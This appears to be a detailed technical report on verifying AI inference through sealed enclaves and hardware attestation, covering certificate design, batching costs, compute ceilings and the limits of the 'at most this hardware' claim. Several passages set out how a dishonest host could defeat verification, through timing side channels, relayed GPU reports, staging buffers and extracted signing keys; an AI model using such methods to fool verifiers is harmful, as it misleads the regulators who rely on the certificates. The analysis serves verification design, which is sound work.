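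The hashes can also reveal information. If the ministry asks a yes-or-no question, anyone who sees the certificate can hash both possible answers and find the one that matches. Tsyrulnikov suggests mixing a secret random number into the hash. Anyone who checks the answer later will then need that number too.

The nonce is also less useful to a later reader than to the ministry, which knows it chose the number that morning. An auditor who opens the file in 2028 doesn't know that, so Tsyrulnikov recommends an outside log that records an independent time for each receipt.

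### What does sealing cost?

Noema predicts that its certificates will have a negligible effect on performance. That is plausible for the cryptography, since hashing a page of text and signing two short statements takes very little computation compared with running a large model. But a negligible effect is much less plausible on a busy server, because of how servers share accelerators between customers.

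To produce each word of an answer, an accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from its memory. This takes about as long for one request as for several dozen, so servers process many requests together in a batch. Suppose a server can answer 32 requests together in ten seconds, or one request alone in eight. In batches, it completes 3.2 requests per second. If it had to seal and answer each request separately, it would complete one every eight seconds, about 26 times slower. The real ratio depends on the model and the chip, but few hosts would accept a slowdown close to this.

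The host could seal a whole batch instead, but it would have to change how it runs the batch. Busy servers usually replace each request as soon as it finishes, and this constant traffic would break the seal. An answer to another customer could carry the ministry's document out, hidden in its text, and the foreign summary could come back in disguised as a new request. The host would have to collect all the encrypted requests first, seal the workload, release the keys, and let nothing in or out until the last answer was finished.

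Customers with short questions would then wait for the longest answer in the batch, and new requests would have to queue or go to another machine. Customers also could not watch their answers appear word by word, unless the sealing program passed the words out without letting anything back in. The certificate is less of a problem, because the sealing program could combine all the output hashes into one signed value that lets each customer check their own answer without seeing the others. Tsyrulnikov's current draft leaves out receipts for more than one inference.

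A second problem is that large models may not fit on one machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that running the most advanced models takes many GPUs, so trusted output from a single chip may not give an auditor enough information. If a model runs on four servers, the seal has to surround all four while still letting them exchange data. Each server would need its own sealing program. The four programs would have to check one another's attestation, confirm that every server was isolated before any of them released the key, and keep the servers sealed until the workload had committed to its output. If one server remained open, the foreign summary could enter through it and reach the others over the permitted links.

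Noema does not describe a version for several machines. Coordinating the sealing programs seems feasible, but it would complicate the trusted software, and the certificate would have to list every accelerator, processor and network card inside the larger boundary.

Sealing also limits what a model can do. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that strict isolation allows programs in enclaves only trivial interfaces to the outside world. A sealed model can't search the web or use software on another machine. This matters more as models do more of their work through such tools. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, counts that shift among the main reasons for regulators to look beyond training. A host could divide a task into several sealed sessions and pass in search results between sessions. But the certificates would cover only what the model did between searches,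 and a "search result" could be a finished summary from the foreign server.

The number of inference requests also makes sealing difficult. Ansari contrasts training customers, who are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, with inference services, which receive huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Hosts would probably reserve some machines for sealed work and offer certificates only to customers who ask for them. But the workload can always distinguish the requests that need sealing, so a host could process those on the declared H100 and send everything else abroad. A sample of valid certificates would then provide no information about the unsealed requests.

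Recording traffic would avoid the conflict with batching, because the server could keep its usual batches. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices called network taps capture evidence of what ran on the host's hardware. The host commits to its records in advance, without knowing which ones evaluators will randomly select to check. But the host would have to accept monitoring equipment in its data centre and give evaluators access to confidential records, which is a much greater burden than installing a sealing program.

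### Has anyone built it?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation of sealed computation or measurements of its overhead, though researchers have built systems that contain parts of it.

The closest system with published measurements is EVOLVE, described by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. It is meant to show customers that the output came from the model they requested, not a smaller one substituted by the provider. EVOLVE rewrites the inference program so that most memory writes, and any call whose destination is decided at run time, pass through a monitor in the enclave's firmware. The monitor records whether the requested model started and finished, and whether any code made a forbidden write or call. An Intel processor then signs a report that covers the input, the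 output and these results.

The researchers tested EVOLVE on small models that classify data such as measurements of iris flowers. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with simple neural networks. The enclave had four virtual processor cores, two gigabytes of memory and no GPU.

These figures are a poor guide to the overhead of sealing a large language model, because EVOLVE's overhead comes from checking memory writes and calls, which a sealing program does not do. EVOLVE also does not stop the inference program from communicating with other machines, so a program that fetched its answer from one would apparently pass every check if it wrote the answer to memory itself. EVOLVE does show that trusted software inside an enclave can supervise an inference program and tie its findings to one input and one output in a hardware-signed report, which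 the sealing program would also need to do.

*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) does something similar for devices with far less computing power than a data-centre server. Its system attaches a proof to each result, so a verifier who knows which model to expect can check that the device captured the input correctly and ran that model on it.

The AIR receipt also has working software. Tsyrulnikov reports successful tests in February 2026 on Amazon's enclaves and on two kinds of Google cloud machine, one of which had an H100 in protected mode. Only the Amazon version completes the full check linking the receipt to the hardware. The receipt from the H100 machine contains evidence about the CPU but not the H100.

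Parts of the certificate exist, including the signed hashes, the nonce and the link between a signing key and an enclave. The seal itself has not been tested around a large model on a GPU. Judging Noema's claim of negligible overhead would require comparing how many requests a busy server completes with and without sealed batches.

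## Why does the result say only that at most this hardware was used?

The sealing program fills in the accelerator line of the sample certificate by looking up which chips the enclave can reach and copying the H100's entity ID into both statements. It would copy the same ID whatever the workload did with the ministry's document. We can link the H100 to the summary only by arguing about where the work could have happened, and that argument rules out other hardware without showing that the H100 was used.

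### The argument

Let H be all the hardware inside the seal: the H100, the Intel processor, and the memory and disks attached to them. Let U be every piece of hardware whose work on the ministry's document contributed to the summary. The argument has three premises:

1. Before the seal closed, no hardware available to the host had read the document.
2. While the seal was closed, nothing that depended on the document crossed it.
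3. The workload committed to the summary before the seal opened.

Suppose a server in another country belonged to U. It would have had to work on the document and get the result to the workload in time to affect the summary. Premise 1 rules this out before the seal closed, and premise 2 rules it out during the session. By premise 3, nothing that arrived later could change the text. So the foreign server was not in U, and the same reasoning applies to all other hardware outside the seal. Everything in U is therefore also in H, written U ⊆ H.

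This is an at-most claim because ⊆ allows U to be all of H or only part of it. None of the premises implies that U equals H, or even that U includes the H100. For a machine with one processor and one H100, the ministry can't tell whether the processor worked alone or with the GPU. For a server with eight GPUs, 256 combinations of active GPUs are possible, including the one in which all eight were idle.

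The claim also remains true if the list of hardware gets longer. A host could seal a machine with seven unused GPUs as well as the one it needs, and "at most these eight" would still be true, but less informative than "at most this one". An entry in the accelerator field means only that the verifier cannot rule that chip out, so the verifier should prefer a short list.

Premise 2 is a form of noninterference, a computer science term for the condition that what one party puts into a system cannot affect what another party gets out. Blocking incoming information is enough for the conclusion about U. If the seal also blocks outgoing information, the ministry can draw the stronger conclusion that no outside hardware processed the document until the seal opened.

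### Answers that leave the H100 idle

Noema's own counterexample is a workload that responds with a hard-coded string. It might request the seal, ignore the document, commit to the sentence "The report reviews recent developments and makes several recommendations", and request reconnection. The certificate would pass all four of the ministry's checks even though the H100 had done nothing.

A ministry that reads its summaries would soon notice that one, but a stored answer would be harder to catch. If the ministry sends a monthly report that changes little, the workload can pass January's report to a foreign server after January's session has ended. In February it can return the foreign summary with the dates and a few figures changed. The processor in Oslo would only have to find those figures in February's report, which it could do in a fraction of a second.

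A host could also charge for a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) and run one with 8 billion. The H100 would then do perhaps a ninth of the promised work. The at-most claim would still be true, because it sets no minimum. Detecting the swap would require a method that identifies the model, such as TOPLOC's fingerprints.

Even the right model does not have to run on the GPU. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes if the host stores each parameter in 16 bits. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the machine has to read nearly all of the 16 gigabytes. A server processor that reads memory at 300 gigabytes per second could therefore write 500 tokens, about a page, in a little under half a minute. The summary would be as good as one from the H100, because the model is the same. Meanwhile, the H100 could be training another model on data the host had loaded earlier,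 and the certificate would still list the H100.

### Why isolation proves more in some other settings

Isolating a prover can support a positive conclusion if the verifier can check the prover's answers. In *Isolated Proofs of Knowledge and Isolated Zero Knowledge*, Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs consider a prover who claims to know a secret but may be forwarding the verifier's questions to an outsider who knows it. In their simplest scheme, the verifier repeatedly picks one of two challenges at random. A prover who knows the secret can answer either challenge, while one who doesn't can prepare for only one.

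If the outsider can send at most ℓ messages during the test, the verifier poses ℓ + κ challenges, where κ is a safety margin. A prover without the secret can get help with ℓ of them and has to guess the rest, so its chance of passing is at most 1 in 2^κ. For κ = 40, that is about one in a trillion. The proof requires a limit only on messages to the prover, which is also the direction that matters for Noema's seal.

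The ministry has no comparable test. The protocol accepts any string as a summary, and writing a good one doesn't require a secret that only the H100 has. Damgård and colleagues place no restriction on communication before their test, so even a prover who passes may have learned the secret from the outsider a minute earlier.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) mentions a different test, a computational puzzle that only a large number of chips in one place could solve in the time allowed. A correct solution would support the claim that at least a certain amount of computing power was available. But the chips would have used that power on the puzzle, so the solution would not show what they contributed to the ministry's summary. Evidence of that contribution has to come from the inference itself, as it does in the design from *A system overview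 for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

### Time and place

The reasoning behind the hardware list also applies to the certificate's other fields. The work took place within the session, so any upper limit on the session also limits the work. The eight seconds in the sample certificate are therefore only the maximum time the work could have taken. Noema gives the example of a workload that sleeps for a minute before it starts, so the session lasts longer than the work.

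To establish the enclave's location, Noema suggests that the sealing program exchange signals with servers in known places and measure the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply takes one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the enclave is within 150 kilometres of the server. The true distance is probably much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and network equipment adds delays. But the host could be using a faster link, so the ministry can conclude only that the enclave is at most 150 kilometres away.

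A circle of that size around Oslo includes a strip of Sweden. If its rules require processing in Norway, the ministry needs measurements from more servers, placed so that the area where their circles overlap lies entirely in Norway. Reuel and colleagues still consider accurately verifying a chip's location an open problem.

### One H100 for sixty seconds

The hardware list and the session length together also limit how much computation went into the answer. If the seal encloses one H100 for 60 seconds, the chip can do at most 60 times the arithmetic it can do in one second.

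Nvidia's current specifications give a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers for the SXM version of the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which developers set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. A footnote in Nvidia's data sheet explains that the rate is half as high without sparsity, and Nvidia's benchmarking guide accordingly uses 989 trillion. The ceiling for the session is then:

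989 × 10¹² operations per second × 60 seconds ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁶ operations

Writing the summary takes far less. For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 500 tokens therefore needs about:

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations

The ceiling is about 7,400 times higher.

The estimate can be checked against the benchmarking guide, which gives 4.74 × 10¹⁴ operations for training Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a sequence of 8,192 tokens. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as inference, so the guide's figure implies about 19 billion operations per inference token, compared with 16 billion in the estimate. Most of the difference comes from the operations that relate the tokens of a long text to each other, which the simple formula leaves out.

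The estimate also leaves out reading the document. If the ministry's report is 10,000 tokens long, reading it takes another 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the ceiling is only about 350 times the work required.

A cautious verifier should use a higher ceiling, because it doesn't know which number format the secret workload uses. With 8-bit numbers and sparsity, the H100's peak is 3,958 trillion operations per second, which raises the ceiling to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. The processor can also do some arithmetic.

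### Shorter seals and smaller machines

The ceiling is proportional to how long the seal lasts and how fast the hardware inside it runs. The table uses a rate of 989 trillion operations per second for each H100 and compares each ceiling with the 8 × 10¹² operations needed to write the summary.

| Hardware inside the seal | Length of the seal | Ceiling in operations | Multiple of the work required |
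|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 60 seconds | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 59,000 |
| One H100 | 60 seconds | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 7,400 |
| One-seventh of an H100 | 60 seconds | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,100 |
| One H100 | 8 seconds | 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 990 |
| One H100 | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 300 |

The one-seventh row is possible because Nvidia's software can split an H100 into as many as seven slices with 10 gigabytes of memory each. If the sealing program gave the workload one slice and blocked the other six, the ceiling would drop to roughly a seventh. The host would have to compress the model, since its 16 gigabytes of weights would not fit into a 10-gigabyte slice.

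The last row is about as low as the ceiling can go for an honest host that runs this model at 16 bits on a full H100, one token at a time. The chip reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 16 gigabytes of weights 500 times takes at least 2.4 seconds. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, and a dishonest host could use them for something else. Even with a perfectly timed seal, the ceiling would therefore be about 300 times the arithmetic the model needs.

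A verifier can still push hosts towards short sessions by rejecting certificates for longer ones. But batching doesn't narrow the gap for an individual customer. If 32 customers share one sealed minute, the chip does more useful work in total, but each customer must allow that its own request may have taken nearly all of it.

A ceiling hundreds or thousands of times above the expected work still rules out much larger computations. Nvidia (2022) described clusters of up to 256 linked H100s with a combined peak of 10¹⁸ operations per second, using 8-bit numbers and sparsity. In a minute, such a cluster could perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 250 times the cautious ceiling for one H100.

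A host might want that much computation for a single question so that a large model can write many drafts and pick the best, or reason at great length before answering. At these peak rates, the cluster could write about 150,000 drafts of 500 tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model, while one H100 could write fewer than 600. If the premises hold, a certificate that lists one H100 shows that the cluster was not used for this document, which the ministry could not have determined from the summary alone.

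### Work done before the seal closed

Under the premises, the workload can use anything that already existed when the seal closed, provided it did not depend on the document. The summary is therefore computed from the document and everything the host had stored in the machine beforehand. The ceiling limits the work of combining the two, but not how much work went into the stored material or where that work took place.

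The largest part of that earlier work is usually training. According to Meta, training Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million GPU-hours on H100s, which would keep a single H100 busy for about 167 years. The model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Nvidia's catalogue page. A certificate for a one-minute session does not include any of this, nor should it, because the training did not depend on the ministry's report. Proving how much computation went into training is a separate problem, and Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to forge the proofs proposed so far with little computation.

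Stored material can also include finished answers. Suppose a customs office asks for a risk rating for one of 100,000 product codes. A foreign cluster could rate every code in advance, and the host could keep the results in a file of a few megabytes. Each sealed session would then only look up one line. The at-most claim would be true, since the machine in Oslo did all the work on that request, but the foreign cluster would have produced every rating.

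A table like this fails for long, unpredictable documents. Thirty terabytes of disk can hold about ten billion summaries of 3,000 characters, a tiny fraction of the number needed to cover every report a ministry might write. The host could instead have a large foreign model write a million sample summaries, then train a small model to imitate them. The small model can summarise a new report entirely inside the seal. Foreign hardware would then have influenced every sentence of the summary, even though it never processed the ministry's report.

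### Why GPU memory does not limit the size of the model

A regulator may want to know that an answer did not come from a model above a certain size. The ceiling on operations is little help, because even a large model can run well below it. Nvidia's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family, implies about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for 500 tokens, less than 1/130 of the ceiling for one H100 over one minute.

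The GPU's memory doesn't strictly limit the size of the model it can run, because the weights don't all have to be on the GPU at once. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, and 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 810, but the host can keep the weights in the machine's ordinary memory and send them to the GPU a few layers at a time. According to Nvidia, the H100's connection to the rest of the machine carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so all 810 gigabytes can pass through in just under 13 seconds. That leaves time for four complete passes in a minute.

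Each pass normally produces one token. Four tokens are too few for a summary but enough for a "yes" or a risk rating. If the host compressed the weights to 4 bits each, the model would shrink to about 200 gigabytes and could produce 18 tokens in the minute. The large model could also influence a longer text if a small model on the GPU drafted the summary and the large one checked the draft in a single pass, marking the first word it would have chosen differently.

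The weights do not even have to fit into ordinary memory. If the machine's disks together read 20 gigabytes per second, they can supply all 810 gigabytes needed for one pass in about 40 seconds.

A limit on model size therefore has to count GPU memory, host memory and every disk inside the seal. A machine with 80 gigabytes of GPU memory, 2 terabytes of host memory and 30 terabytes of disk can hold about 32 terabytes, or 64 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. If the seal lasts only a minute, the workload could use what was already in memory and read another 1.2 terabytes from disk, for a total of about 6.6 trillion parameters. A shorter seal would reduce only the part read from disk, because the host can fill the memory before the session starts.

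To exclude the 405-billion-parameter model, even compressed to 4 bits, the regulator would have to require a machine with less than about 200 gigabytes of total storage, including memory and disks. The limit would have to be lower still if the host could compress the model further. The sample certificate would also need new fields, since it lists the processor and the H100 but not the memory or disks.

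## What must be true for the "at most" claim to hold?

The "at most" claim holds only if the list of hardware is correct and the seal around that hardware is intact. The ministry in Norway can't inspect either one. It has only signed reports from a machine the host owns, and a dishonest host would want those reports to be wrong.

### Is the list of hardware complete and genuine?

A device that only imitates an H100 could pass its work over a private cable to a cluster abroad. Even if the sealing program closed every network connection it could detect, the certificate would still list one H100.

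A signed GPU report prevents this, because the imitation has no key that Nvidia has certified. The sealing program should therefore refuse to seal a machine if the workload can reach an accelerator that cannot sign. One version of Intel's attestation software also returns an error if any GPU on the system is unsupported. That may annoy an ordinary customer, but it is the right behaviour for an inventory, because an error leaves the host without one certificate, while a silently skipped GPU would make the list false.

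Completeness looks harder to achieve. The host controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines and determines which devices each one can detect, so a sealing program inside a virtual machine cannot list everything in the server.

A chip that cannot exchange data with the workload cannot help run it, so the "at most" claim can hold without accounting for every chip in the machine. In a server with eight GPUs, the host can give one to the sealed enclave and seven to other customers, and "at most this H100" will still be true if nothing connects the enclave's GPU to the other seven. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a hypervisor can start a second enclave on the same machine and the first cannot detect it. This is a serious problem for an inspector who wants to account for everything the machine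 does, but it can make the "at most" claim false only if the two enclaves can communicate. So the sealing program should start from the paths out of the workload's container, and either close each one or attest whatever is at the other end.

Some devices at the other end contain their own processors. Nvidia's BlueField-3, for example, is a network card with general-purpose processor cores. If such a card stays inside the seal, the certificate has to list it.

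The list can also change during a session. Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host can detach GPUs, reattach them and move them between virtual machines. The sample certificate names the same H100 in its opening and closing statements, but that alone would not rule out the host attaching a second GPU for part of the eight seconds in between. The sealing program therefore has to refuse new devices until the session ends.

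A host may not be able to shorten its list by assigning a workload only part of a GPU. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested Google cloud machines with an Intel enclave and an H100. It could not switch on the feature that splits the GPU into slices, and did not find out why. On machines like these, the host would have to list the whole H100 even if the workload needed only a seventh of it.

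### Which paths does the seal have to close?

The network is the obvious path and probably the easiest to close. Enclaves already treat the host's network card as untrusted, so the sealing program can disconnect the card without knowing its make or model.

Attestation of the network card matters only if the card has to stay connected, for example because the model runs on four servers. Nvidia now supports attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, on BlueField-3, and on the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs. An attested card has a known identity and known firmware, but its report does not show where the cable goes. The sealing programs on the four servers would also have to encrypt their traffic with keys that only they hold, and reject all other traffic.

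Links between GPUs are harder to protect on the H100. In the eight-GPU server that Gu and colleagues used, every GPU connects to four switches over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Newer software lets one enclave use several of these GPUs together, but they encrypt only their traffic with the processor, not their traffic with each other, because encryption would slow it down. Somebody who controlled a switch could tamper with the data passing through it, and in principle could insert results from elsewhere. Nvidia was expected to add encryption to these links with Blackwell. On a machine without it, a certificate for several GPUs is reliable only if nobody uses the switches to tamper with the data. A certificate for one GPU needs evidence that its links to the other seven are off.

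Shared storage can also act as a network path, because a disk that the workload reads over a network could return the foreign summary as the contents of a file. Nvidia's list of attestable devices does not include disks, but the sealing program can check a disk's contents instead of its identity. It can hash the contents before it releases the key to the ministry's document, then check every block the workload reads against those hashes. Linux already has a tool for this, dm-verity, which CENSUS mentions as a way to check the GPU driver. With these checks, even a disk in another country could supply only data that existed before the seal closed.

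The host might also be able to pass an answer to the workload through the machine's memory. The H100 cannot read an enclave's private memory, so software in the enclave encrypts the data and leaves it in a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the enclave, the GPU and the host can all access. Gu and colleagues observed that Nvidia's user-level software, which runs as part of the application, does some of this encryption itself. In Noema's scheme, that software would be inside the workload's container. If the workload can read the buffer directly, the host could leave an answer there without using a network connection, so blocking inbound connections to the container, as Noema suggests, would not prevent this. The sealing program would have to manage the buffer on the workload's behalf, or the host would need newer hardware that doesn't need the buffer.

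Even with all of these paths closed, the enclave still shares parts of the processor with the host's software. Intel's security notice *TDXRay* (2026) concerns research in which a malicious cloud host could infer an enclave's data from cache behaviour and timing. This leak does not affect the at-most claim, because the information flows out of the enclave. But a host could also send information in by deliberately varying the timing, which a workload designed to cooperate could read as a message. Intel advises software inside the enclave to follow its guidelines on side channels, but this helps only if the software is designed to keep its data secret.

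Whether this matters depends on the hidden channel's capacity. At 1,000 bits per second and eight bits per character, the 3,000-character summary would take 24 seconds to send, three times as long as the session in the sample certificate. However, the workload contains a language model, which can compress text very well. At one bit per character, the summary would take three seconds. A risk rating needs only a few bits. A perfect seal against a host that designed its workload to cheat is therefore probably unrealistic. The verifier can reduce the risk by insisting on short sessions and requiring the host to reserve the whole processor for the enclave.

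### Is the attested GPU attached to this enclave?

A GPU's signed report does not show which computer the GPU is plugged into, so a host could keep an H100 outside the sealed machine to answer challenges and run the work on a different chip inside it. The certificate would then name the H100 instead of the chip that did the work. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) showed that a verifier could accept a GPU report from another computer as if the GPU were local.

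An encrypted session is one way to bind the two. When an H100 starts in protected mode, the driver inside the enclave and the GPU agree on a shared secret. The driver and GPU then derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic, according to Gu and colleagues. A device without these keys cannot decrypt the work the enclave sends or return results the enclave will accept. If the chip that holds the keys is also the chip that signed the report, a substitute in the GPU slot cannot do the work in its place.

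Someone has to check that the chip that exchanges keys is the same chip that signs the report. Gu and colleagues describe the key exchange and the signed report as separate steps, both of which go through the driver. CENSUS warns that a compromised driver could interfere with the exchange, and that the GPU's report does not cover the driver. Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's report, which covers the software in the enclave.

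Intel's composite attestation, which checks the processor and GPU together, does not solve this because the evidence for each starts out separate. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU can be "local or remote". That may suit a customer who wants protected computing on a GPU in another server, but it does not help the ministry.

CENSUS had to build the connection by hand, because Intel's combined procedure did not yet work on Google's machines in April 2025. Its method has three steps:

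1. A program in the enclave creates a certificate for itself and puts the certificate's hash, together with the client's nonce, in the processor's signed report.
2. The client checks the report, then opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of that certificate can answer.
3. The program attests the GPU and sends the result over that connection.

The client then knows that this enclave delivered the GPU result, but still relies on the program to have queried the GPU that the enclave is actually using. That is acceptable in Noema's scheme if the sealing program sends the query, because the ministry can read that program's source code and check its hash. Gloria Z describes a similar arrangement at Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference. Tinfoil's boot program runs before the application, fetches attestations from the attached GPUs, and adds the outcome to the report that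 the processor signs.

Newer platforms with Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO are meant to move the binding from the driver into the hardware. In both, the processor's side first authenticates the device and checks its measurements. The two sides then encrypt the link between them, and the enclave accepts or rejects the device. The processor lets the device read and write the enclave's private memory directly only after the enclave accepts it. Direct access would also remove the staging buffer, and with it the hidden path through shared memory.

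This hardware route was still incomplete in early 2026. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February, with more planned for later versions. Nvidia's driver at the time still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Gu and colleagues expect the feature on Blackwell but do not mention it for the H100, so the machine outside Oslo may never have it.

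Another approach is to detect relayed evidence directly. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for two Intel enclaves that must verify they are on the same machine. Each enclave derives a key from the processor's secrets. If they run on the same processor and have the same software signer, they get the same key, so one enclave can reject evidence that the other did not produce locally. The researchers built a working prototype and checked the protocol with a formal verification tool. The protocol cannot be extended directly to an H100 because the GPU has no access to the processor's secrets.

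The enclave could also time the GPU's replies, much as the sealing program times signals to distant servers. A reply within one microsecond would place the GPU at most 150 metres away. Computing a signature takes much longer than that and would hide the extra distance, so the test would need a very simple challenge that the GPU can answer almost immediately using the session keys. The test would also detect a genuine H100 that the host had connected from another building. That H100 is the chip on the list, so the "at most" claim would still hold, but the certificate's location would be wrong.

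The 2025 research relied on physical access to the machine, and the processor vendors do not intend to fix the weaknesses it exposed. Intel stated in a notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that its protection still does not cover such attacks. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. All the remedies for binding a GPU therefore assume an uncompromised processor, because a host that can forge the processor's report can also forge the evidence for the driver and the session.

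### How much software does the ministry have to trust?

Trask and colleagues' evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows what a trusted computing base looks like in practice. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, handled the secret prompts. The table lists what an outsider could check.

| Part of the system | What an outsider could check | What remained a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's microcode and security firmware | The version, which affects the key that signs the report | The code, which Intel does not publish |
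| The enclave's operating system, from Google | The source code and the expected hashes | That the published source produced this exact build |
| PySyft, the open-source evaluation software | The source code and its hash | That someone had reviewed the code well enough |
| Gemini's inference code | The parts that use open libraries | The proprietary parts |
| The H100 | Nvidia's signed report | Nvidia's closed firmware |
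| The attestation report | The signed result | Google's services, which signed and verified it |

The operating system was almost fully checkable. Google publishes its source code, and an outside party has validated its build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can reproduce the same file.

Some of Gemini's inference code remained uninspected, which was a bigger gap. Rewriting the code so that its hidden parts called only approved functions was too much work for the project, and AVERI knowingly accepted this gap.

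That was reasonable for a test between cooperating organisations that mainly wanted to keep prompts from leaking into training data. It would be much weaker evidence if the concern were Google itself, which owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google, and intend to revisit it.

Noema's scheme can tolerate inference code that nobody has inspected, because the sealing program is supposed to confine it. The scheme therefore relies heavily on the boundary between the two programs. A container shares its operating-system kernel with everything else in the same virtual machine, and the inference code needs constant access to the GPU driver, which runs in that kernel. If the inference code exploited a flaw in the kernel or driver, it could take over the sealing program after the machine had measured it, and the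 certificates would still contain the right hashes.

Removing everything unnecessary from the operating system makes this less likely. Gloria Z notes that having no kernel would be ideal, but the GPU driver needs one. A stronger design would put the sealing program in a separate layer below the workload's operating system. Microsoft's cloud already has such a layer inside its enclaves. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that the layer is open source but that its published code can't be matched to the code actually running. A sealing program in that layer would be no more convincing without a reproducible build.

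The measurements also have to cover every setting that affects the seal. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which identified incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. If an unmeasured configuration file listed the network interfaces for the sealing program to close, a host could leave one off the list without changing the program's hash.

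The ministry cannot inspect some of the lower layers itself. On the machines that CENSUS tested, Google let customers verify the start-up firmware's hash but did not publish its source. Outsiders also could not rebuild the Intel module that isolates the enclave, so they had to accept its hash as given. Trask and colleagues find closed components at this level easier to accept because every customer gets the same ones, so an operator cannot use them to target one victim. That gives some reassurance to a company worried about its prompts, but less if a government could pressure the vendor into weakening the component for everyone.

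The vendors could also forge the evidence. CENSUS concludes that Intel could re-sign an altered report so that it passes as genuine, but considers this unlikely. Gloria Z argues that parties to a treaty probably could not accept relying only on vendors from one country. The machine in Oslo relies on Intel and Nvidia, both American. Norway may accept that, but a rival of the United States probably would not.

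### What if the owner opens the machine?

With second-hand parts and less than $1,000, Chuang and colleagues built equipment that can observe the memory traffic of current server processors. They used it to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. A host with such a key could sign any report, so the ministry might receive a perfect certificate from a computer with no enclave or seal.

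GPUs are better protected against this kind of attack than server processors because a GPU's memory is inside the chip's package. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to reach the memory is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A server processor's memory sits on separate modules that plug into slots. The sealing program runs on the server processor, so it has the weaker protection.

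The vendors' position makes sense for ordinary cloud computing. After an earlier attack of this kind, the advice was to run servers in secure physical environments, with cloud providers that offer independent physical security (The Hacker News, 2025). A customer who follows this advice relies on the provider's guards to keep attackers away from the hardware. This does not protect a ministry that suspects the host itself, because the guards work for the host. Gloria Z considers these physical attacks relatively easy for a state that owns the chips and wants to cheat on a treaty.

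One answer is to enclose the processor, memory modules and GPU in a tamper-evident case, which shows visible damage if somebody opens it. The case would have to cover the whole machine, since a seal on the GPU alone would leave the memory slots exposed. It would also make repairs harder. Memory modules and GPUs fail regularly in a large data centre, and an inspector would have to attend each replacement or reseal the machine afterwards.

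A visible seal also reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it, and a stolen key keeps working until then. A case that erased its secrets when opened would respond faster. But it couldn't erase Intel's root keys, which are fused into the processor, so the case would need its own key and would have to co-sign each certificate. Research on chips that resist probing could eventually make this simpler. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year research programme to build a signing chip that stores no key and instead regenerates it from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy.

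A verifier could instead accept certificates only from machines in data centres whose operators it trusts. According to the post, Amazon and Microsoft both sign evidence that a machine is running in their cloud, although Amazon's system does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's do. Google provides no such signature for its ordinary Intel enclaves, so a verifier cannot tell whether a report came from a Google data centre or from a machine elsewhere.

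Google does sign the results from Confidential Space, the managed service that Trask and colleagues used. Relying on Google's signature was a weakness if Google was the suspect, but the signature was also their evidence that the machine was in Google's possession.

Smaller hosts have fewer options. Under Intel's published scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, an operator signs the platform instance ID of each processor it controls. The software for it had not been released when the post was written, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a processor, but visiting every processor does not scale well. According to the post, every blockchain network that relies on enclaves and published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission checks beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

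These schemes show who controls the machine. That helps if the ministry distrusts a small company that rents servers from Microsoft, but not if it distrusts Microsoft itself or a government that can order Microsoft to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

If the owner is the suspect, the verifier has to send its own inspector, who can look for added equipment, compare the machine with its declared contents and record the identity of each processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors known to be in secure locations. Such a list would block reports signed with a key from any other processor, but not reports signed with a key that the host had extracted from a listed one.

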